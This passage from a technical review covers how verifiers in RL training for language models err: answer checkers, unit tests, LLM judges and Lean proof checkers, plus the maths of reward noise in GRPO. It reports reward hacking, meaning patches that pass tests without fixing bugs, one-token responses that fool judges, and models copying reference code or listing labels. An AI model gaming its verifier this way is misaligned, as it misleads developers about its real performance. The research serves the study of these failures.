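| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

A human reader would easily see that some of the rejected answers are right. One gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4, and another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the equivalent binomial coefficient. Recall also fell as the models became stronger, because strong models solve harder questions, whose answers these rules handle badly. The figures don't count mistakes in the key, since GPT-4o judged only whether an answer matched it.

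Checkers reject many correct answers because of formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers on rewritten answers from a key, without using any model's answers. Each rewrite keeps the answer's meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36, so every rejection is a mistake. Xin rewrote 4,990 answers and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations were different settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. Most of these would disappear if the checker tidied the text before comparing it.

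These percentages don't show the error rates in a training run, because real models add stray full stops less often than the audit did. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four scores don't come from exactly the same test. About 2,000 of the answers were synthetic, and excluding them narrows the range to 57.5% to 88.3%.

One of the four checkers produced false positives in a regular pattern because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. If the answer to a counting problem is 123,456, for example, any whole number within 12 of it passes. When Xin gave the checker answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them if the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward. Its average false-positive rate on these answers, 16%, is therefore not accurate for either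 group. The checker also returned no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites, and a loop that treats a crash as a rejection would penalize the model for those.

### Test suites

Tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, but they can also reject correct ones. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and uses tests to decide whether the model's patch (a set of changes to the code) solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The organizers discarded 68.3% of the screened tasks in all, and 500 of the roughly 540 that remained make up SWE-bench Verified.

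This review did not remove all the errors. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from the set and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for models, and tests that reject correct work make a task look hard. Its July audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites both audits and notes that the February audit measured false negatives, while his own measured false positives.

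Rajan used a language model as an attacker on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each patch that passed, together with the real fix, on 6 to 12 inputs. If their behaviour differed on any of these, the patch counted as an exploit. The attackers were two of Anthropic's Claude models:

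| Attacker | Saw part of the real fix | Tasks with an exploit | Difference appears on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The same tests look more than twice as weak against the stronger attacker, so a figure like this means little unless the attacker is named. The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the real fix and still be a valid alternative. Some exploits were blatant, such as one that configured secure connections only for the exact file names in the tests. When the attacker could not see the real fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix, so comparing each patch with the real fix also prevented false alarms.

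An attacker shows what the tests allow, not what a model submits when it is trying to solve the task. To study the latter, Rajan used SWE-smith, a public collection of attempts by coding agents. Its developers kept 5,016 attempts because they passed the tests, and trained a model on them. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the real fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the bug report describes. A reviewing model judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong. One of them removed security checks from a login service. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third, where the review was stricter. No person labelled any of these cases.

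The measured false-positive rate of a test suite depends on how strictly reviewers define a wrong answer. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed (0.9%), while another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews called it wrong, and he describes his figure as a lower bound. TestJack used different models and attempts as well as a different rule, so the two figures don't settle how often DeepSWE's tests accept wrong patches.

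Larger test suites can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejects, but that inspection found only about half of these programs to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used extended suites as their ground truth, so some of the false positives they counted may have been correct programs.

Tests for scientific results need a different kind of audit. Rajan took the reference outputs of 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. The official graders for 35 tasks accepted nothing clearly wrong, but the other five accepted some of the corrupted outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it passed a table in which every location of that minimum was missing. An agent with an hour per task to attack the graders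 had exploited none of these five, although it finished only four of them. An attacker looks for shortcuts, so it can miss a grader that is far too lenient but has no shortcut the attacker would try.

### Repairing a test suite

A better test must reject wrong patches and still accept correct ones. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits he had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the real fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some of those 65 imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behavior.

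A second model then judged whether each test would block the exploit. Running the tests could check 61 of its yes answers, and 31 of those were correct. Its verdicts implied that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on such verdicts and reported nine of eleven tasks repaired.

The remedy is to run each new test on the real fix, which must pass, and on the wrong fix, which must fail. Rajan used this method to produce working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes he confirmed in SWE-smith. One run of the repair procedure on eleven SWE-bench tasks cost $3.60 in model calls, and the audit of the third training set cost $2.51.

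Human labour costs much more. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, with one attempt at each before seeing the tests and one after, and it found exploits for 23 of them. Even a working test lets some wrong patches through. This kind of repair also requires a real fix for the task, which new tasks often lack.

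### LLM judges

LLM judges can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for converting angles, but they also accept many more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Acceptance by this judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 2.5, compared with 18 for the verifier in the earlier example. If one answer in ten is correct, 78% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong.

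Some judges also approve responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept rewarding them.

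Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this sort, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B approved 66% of these responses on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 approved less than 1%. Larger judges were not always more reliable, as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B approved only 9%. Asking the judge to reason before deciding, or taking a majority vote over several judgments, did not reliably help.

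The wording of the judge's instructions probably matters as much as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer on a similar range of judges, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of these answers. Their standard prompt for models like this one left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question made judges much harder to fool, perhaps because a judge that sees only two answers can do little except compare them.

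Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be fooled. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge on examples of correct grading. Its recall on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose too, but misleading opening phrases fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22% before training. Judges that give a verdict directly were harder to fool than those that first write out their reasoning, which gives the response more opportunity to steer them. The larger of two direct-verdict judges accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of attack.

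Targeted training can remove known weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture rejected nearly all the empty responses, and its grades still closely matched those of human graders. A larger judge trained the same way accepted some of the empty responses about 5% of the time on one set of open-ended questions. Gupta and Joshi note that this defence has been tested only on fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy in training can continue to produce new ones that the judge wrongly accepts.

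### Proof checkers

A proof checker guarantees only that a proof is valid for the formal statement it receives. If someone has translated a problem badly into that statement, a valid proof may establish something other than the intended result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks written for Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and checking proofs. The benchmarks and their later versions contain about 10,000 problems.

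Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Many were only warnings, such as a possible division by zero, but 398 came with mechanical proof of a real fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem often appears in several versions of a benchmark.

The faults can make a problem easier or impossible. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version contained only the inequality. In another, the translator wrote a condition that nothing can satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a trivial proof that didn't require solving the problem. Lean's conventions also cause mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that is correct on paper can be false in Lean even though it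 looks the same.

Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them. One benchmark states that the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where $u = y - 2x$. The pair $x = 0$, $y = 1$ solves the equation but makes the left side $\sqrt{3}$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$. The source had swapped $x$ and $u$. No prover can prove a false statement, so an error like this acts as a false negative, while a trivially true statement acts as a false positive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting such statements could raise or lower a prover's reported score.

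The software around a proof checker can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let one proof command report success even though the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, had not verified the result in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Rajan found a similar flaw in a benchmark task, where a proof passed after the attacker's code had switched off one of the kernel's checks. The earlier claim that proof checkers have no false positives holds only when a sound kernel actually runs, on a statement that means what its author intended. Software that translates answers into formal statements often gets the meaning wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that does this translation and then tries to prove the statements, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

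### Why some verifiers reject and others accept

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to reject correct responses or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test or a model. A check that compares a response with a single reference matches only a few forms of the right answer, so it tends to reject correct responses that look different. A check for a few properties accepts any response that has them, including wrong ones. Answer checkers usually make the first error because they mostly compare responses with a reference, and test suites usually make the second because they mostly check for properties.

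The same reasoning explains several exceptions. Xin's checker with a numerical tolerance tested for a property, closeness to the answer key, so it accepted wrong answers that were close enough. A unit test that requires a detail the task didn't specify works like a comparison with one solution, so it rejects valid alternatives.

Who writes a verifier matters because not every author has a correct solution to test it on. Developers usually write tests for a fix they already have, so the tests accept at least one correct program. A model that writes a verifier from a task description alone has no such solution. Zhang and colleagues studied verifiers that models wrote this way and found that they erred mostly by rejecting correct work, as Rajan's repair tests did. Learned judges can also err mostly in this direction. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2%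 of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

Some of the apparent pattern also comes from which responses auditors check. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Such an audit can find only false negatives. Rajan's attackers had to produce patches that passed, so they could find only false positives. Wrongful rejections are also easier to notice, because a strong model failing a simple problem gives people a reason to investigate, while nothing similar draws attention to a wrong answer that earns full reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) showed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect such answers, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted responses by other means.

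## What verifier errors do to training

Training with a faulty verifier can work almost as well as training with a perfect one, or it can destroy abilities the model already had. The outcome depends less on the share of responses the verifier misjudges than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if it is equally likely for all equally correct responses, and systematic if it depends on the question or on something in the response, such as a keyword. A model can learn to use such a keyword, but it can't make a random error more likely by changing its wording.

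### How random errors weaken the signal

Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic for random errors. Write $r^*$ for the intended reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward that the verifier gives. A wrong response earns a reward with probability FPR, and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate. One formula for the average reward covers both cases:

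$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

The factor $J$ is known as the Youden index and equals TPR − FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a share $a$ of the responses is correct, the group's expected average is FPR + $Ja$, and the subtraction leaves

$$J\,(r^* - a)$$

The false-positive rate cancels because it raises every response's expected reward equally. With a perfect verifier the result would be $r^* - a$, so random errors shrink the signal by the factor $J$ without changing its direction.

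Suppose a verifier has a 10% false-positive rate and a 30% false-negative rate, so that $J$ = 0.6. Correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. If half the group is correct, the group average is 0.4, so correct responses average 0.3 above it and wrong ones 0.3 below. With a perfect verifier, both differences would be 0.5.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the average advantage of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. At 50% accuracy, the division has about the same effect with either verifier, since $\sigma$ is about 0.49 in the example and 0.5 with a perfect verifier. The effects differ greatly as the model approaches 100% accuracy. A perfect verifier then gives nearly identical rewards, so $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero and the gap in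 advantage widens. The noisy verifier still rejects 30% of correct answers at random, so its $\sigma$ stays large. By Rad and colleagues' equation, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes about twice as long with this verifier as with a perfect one, and going from 50% to 99% takes about four times as long.

The sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is above zero, accuracy keeps rising and would eventually reach 100%, so noise affects only how fast the model learns. If $J$ is zero, correct and wrong responses are equally likely to earn a reward, and the model drifts. If $J$ is below zero, wrong responses earn rewards more often than correct ones, and training drives accuracy toward zero. These predictions leave out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, accuracy settles where the penalty balances the effect of the rewards, at a level that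 depends on $J$, and longer training alone does not bring it to 100%.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
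|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The boundary is at zero, as the theory predicts. The claim about the eventual outcome of training is still open, because the runs ended while their accuracies were far apart.

The two rows with $J$ = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, as Rad and colleagues conclude. The formula $J/\sigma$ gives a reason to expect this early in training. At 13% accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for the verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs, so the first produces larger advantages. Above 50% accuracy, the first verifier has the larger $\sigma$, so random false negatives may do more harm than random false positives to a model that already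 solves most of its problems.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Some models learn well from very poor reward signals. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for whole questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and correct ones did not. With 40% of the questions reversed, $J$ is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. With 50% reversed, $J$ is zero, and the model learned nothing.

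Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied whether it matters how verifier errors are spread. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where each problem has three unit tests and the reward is the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of responses. Without reversals, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

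When results were flipped separately for each response at a rate of 10%, the best scores of Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B, were 3.0 to 4.6 points below those of their clean runs, compared with less than one point when 10% of whole groups were flipped. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the difference could be real for an algebraic reason. Flipping a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. For example, in a group of four, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0, 1, 1 and 1. When this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average update is $1 - 2p$ times the clean one, so it still points in the right direction for any $p$ below one half.

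If all four responses in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. But when rewards are flipped separately, a single flip gives a wrong response an advantage of 1.73, and training reinforces it. Separate flips favor a different wrong response each time, so they don't consistently reinforce any particular mistake, but they make the updates noisier.

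Other models tolerate much less noise than $J$ predicts. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, which gives a $J$ of 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points. Part of the apparent sensitivity to noise may therefore come from the training setup.

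Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates. Still, random errors don't make the true score fall while the reward rises when $J$ is above zero.

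### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

To see what systematic errors do, Egashira and colleagues planted them in a verifier that was otherwise perfect. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate such problems without limit and check every answer exactly, so the true accuracy was always known. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Egashira and colleagues then tested them on 500 new problems:

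| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
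| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo still scored 13.5 points lower with random rejections than with an error-free verifier. In an extreme case of systematic false negatives, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

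Systematic false positives had worse effects. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. Responses within each group then had identical rewards, which left almost no training signal, and accuracy stopped rising. Comparing these plateaus with the starting accuracy overstates the gain from training, because sampling less randomly from the untrained Qwen model raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

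The same kind of error can have very different results depending on which keyword it rewards. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it reached after clean training, so it had lost reliability more than ability. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write what looked like a program, followed by made-up output. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

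Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than others. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo on about 60 different three-word triggers, one at a time. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

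| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A trigger that appears with correct work leads to a plateau, whether it starts out common or rare. A trigger that appears with wrong work leads to collapse if it starts out common, as when the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering. If it starts out rare, it tends to disappear, probably because correct arithmetic spreads faster and soon earns the same reward without the trigger.

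Gupta and Joshi summarize the damage as tracking the conditional advantage multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. But Egashira and colleagues report these as two separate factors, and the product does not fit the results for the four triggers. It is closest to zero for "let me verify" (about −0.008) and "add the first" (about 0.011), yet "add the first" did far more harm than "let me verify".

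A low error rate at the start gives little protection. If 1% of wrong responses contain the trigger and the verifier makes no other mistakes, $J$ is 0.99, which predicts almost normal training. But the formula treats all wrong responses alike, and those with the trigger always earn the reward. Once the model has learned to produce them, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ approaches zero. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse than with the full range, probably because training now pushed the model's answers toward that side.

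Small tolerances can also do harm when the model is already close. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a plateau at a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, the same as the checker in Xin's audit, and collapsed at every other tolerance. The "python" error did not affect this model because it never wrote the word during training.

Egashira and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the damage. When the verifier rewarded the trigger "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it. When a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, so the models could learn arithmetic only from the perfect verifier's rewards.

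The errors were planted, but the pattern held across three random seeds, under two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model. These runs don't measure how often a real verifier has an error that a model can exploit on every question.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Rajan noted that his audits had not compared a model trained on leaky tests with one trained on better tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran that comparison and registered the main predictions and thresholds in advance. Zhang trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps in two sets of runs, with five random seeds each. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extended tests, about 105 per task.

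The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks when Zhang scored both with extended tests. The 95% upper bound on the loss in score was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. The loss also stayed within the margin in repeat experiments with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model.

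These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time, so they do not average out as random flips do. They probably had a small effect because the model had nothing general to learn from them. A gap in one task's tests rewards a mistake on that task only, whereas a keyword like "python" earned a reward on every question. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewards that went to these mistakes did not grow during training, even in runs twice as long. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A trick that works across many tasks, such as altering the test files, would give the model something general to learn and could have a larger effect.

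Zhang also compared two imperfect verifiers, since the extended MBPP tests probably reject some correct programs. Comparing a suite that passes incorrect programs with one that rejects correct ones may understate the benefit of an accurate suite.

The leaks did little harm here, but they were easy to find in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half the false positives.

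### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know how often a verifier errs, they can allow for it in the training algorithm. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two corrections. The backward correction needs both error rates and replaces each reward with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

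For the verifier with a 10% false-positive rate and a 30% false-negative rate, an accepted response now gets 1.5 and a rejected one about −0.17. A correct response averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0, as intended. The weakness of this method is that it divides by $J$. If $J$ were 0.1, single rewards would be as large as 10, and the updates would become erratic.

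The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from each accepted response by FNR and from each rejected one by FNR − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the average update, not its direction.

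GRPO would undo the backward correction if it were applied to the raw rewards, because GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. For example, correcting the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 gives 1.5 and three values of −0.17, but both sets of rewards produce one advantage of 1.73 and three of −0.58. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after this step. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

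The corrections produced larger measured gains on planted errors than on natural ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when they planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. A related method by El Mansouri and colleagues raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when reward models supplied the rewards.

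Egashira and colleagues point out that such a correction effectively changes the learning rate. The derivation of $J$ supports this, because if random errors only make the signal smaller, a correction can only make it larger again. A correction cannot help when the errors change the direction of learning. The forward correction failed when the reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against a false positive that the policy could exploit.

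### When a more accurate verifier adds little

Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers, which grades far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify. Using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, probably because rule-based checkers mostly make errors that do little harm to training. If a checker accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, $J$ is 0.86, and a perfect verifier would strengthen the signal by about 16%. For a model still far from perfect accuracy, this is worth little more than some extra training steps.

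The model may also learn to avoid these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite models that learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify checks. A better verifier then has fewer wrongly rejected answers to correct. Better verification can help somewhat more when many false negatives remain. For example, having a small model recheck rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

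A more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit. When Huang and colleagues used a judge they had trained on examples of correct grading as the reward, the policy learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and from about step 450 the judge's rewards no longer tracked true accuracy. Training with the rule-based checker gave a lower final score than ideal but did not fail in this way.

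A verifier's accuracy also changes as the policy improves, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. So accuracy can separate very poor verifiers from good ones, but it is a weak guide to which good verifier will train the better model.

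### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Their results may not hold for other model families, because the same errors can affect those models differently, as they did Llama-3.1-8B, and because some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results come from a single run, or from one policy paired with one judge.

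It is unclear whether larger models would exploit verifier errors more or less. They solve more problems honestly, so they have less to gain from these errors, but they also produce a wider range of behaviour, so they are more likely to come across a trigger. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers that score long tasks by coding agents, but no study of how errors in those verifiers affect training. The $J$ formula has no counterpart for errors that a policy can exploit. For now, the practical course is to measure both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

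## How AI systems game their verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted the keywords that their models learned to exploit. In ordinary training, developers often unknowingly leave flaws in the verifier, and models can learn to exploit those too.

### How optimization finds a flaw

A model can find ways to game its verifier without intending to cheat. It samples its responses partly at random, so a large training run produces many that nobody would have predicted. One run described below generated 256 responses at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in all, so a trick that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up about five times. If the trick satisfies the verifier, it earns a reward, and training reinforces it "just as it would reinforce a real solution", in the words of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models.

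GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model can't solve, because the only response in its group to earn a reward gets the largest advantage. *Kevin* (2025), an account of training models to write fast code for graphics chips, reports that small models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. When none of their own code worked, the copies were probably the only responses that earned a reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately.

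*Kevin* switched to a stronger model, which could earn rewards without cheating, but the model found a subtler shortcut. It rewrote the simple operations in a task and left the slow one, which was the one worth speeding up, to the existing library. *Kevin* then gave zero reward to any response that called the library's functions.

An exploit can also spread across problems faster than real skill does. Learning to program better helps with many problems, but only gradually, whereas a way of fooling the test software may work on all of them at once. As the model uses the exploit more often, the measured reward keeps rising while the intended reward levels off or falls. This looks like a successful run on a chart of the training reward, so developers can tell the difference only by reading the responses or scoring them with a better verifier.

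### Listing labels instead of finding rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses with two verifiers and found that the scores diverged. Each task described some trains, their cars and their directions. The model had to find a rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The lenient verifier checked only whether the answer gave each listed train the right direction, so an answer that just named the eastbound trains passed, even though it didn't give a rule that could be applied to other trains.

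The stricter verifier gave the trains and cars new names before checking the answer, but kept their colours and other properties the same. A real rule still works after this change, but an answer that lists the old names fails. Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first verifier but failed the stricter one.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were then trained for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the lenient verifier, the lenient and strict scores rose together until about step 250. After that the lenient score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The two runs differed only in the verifier, so this is good evidence that the lenient check caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one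 small model and one kind of puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to finished models. The last column covers the hardest quarter of the puzzles and counts only answers that passed the stricter check:

| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
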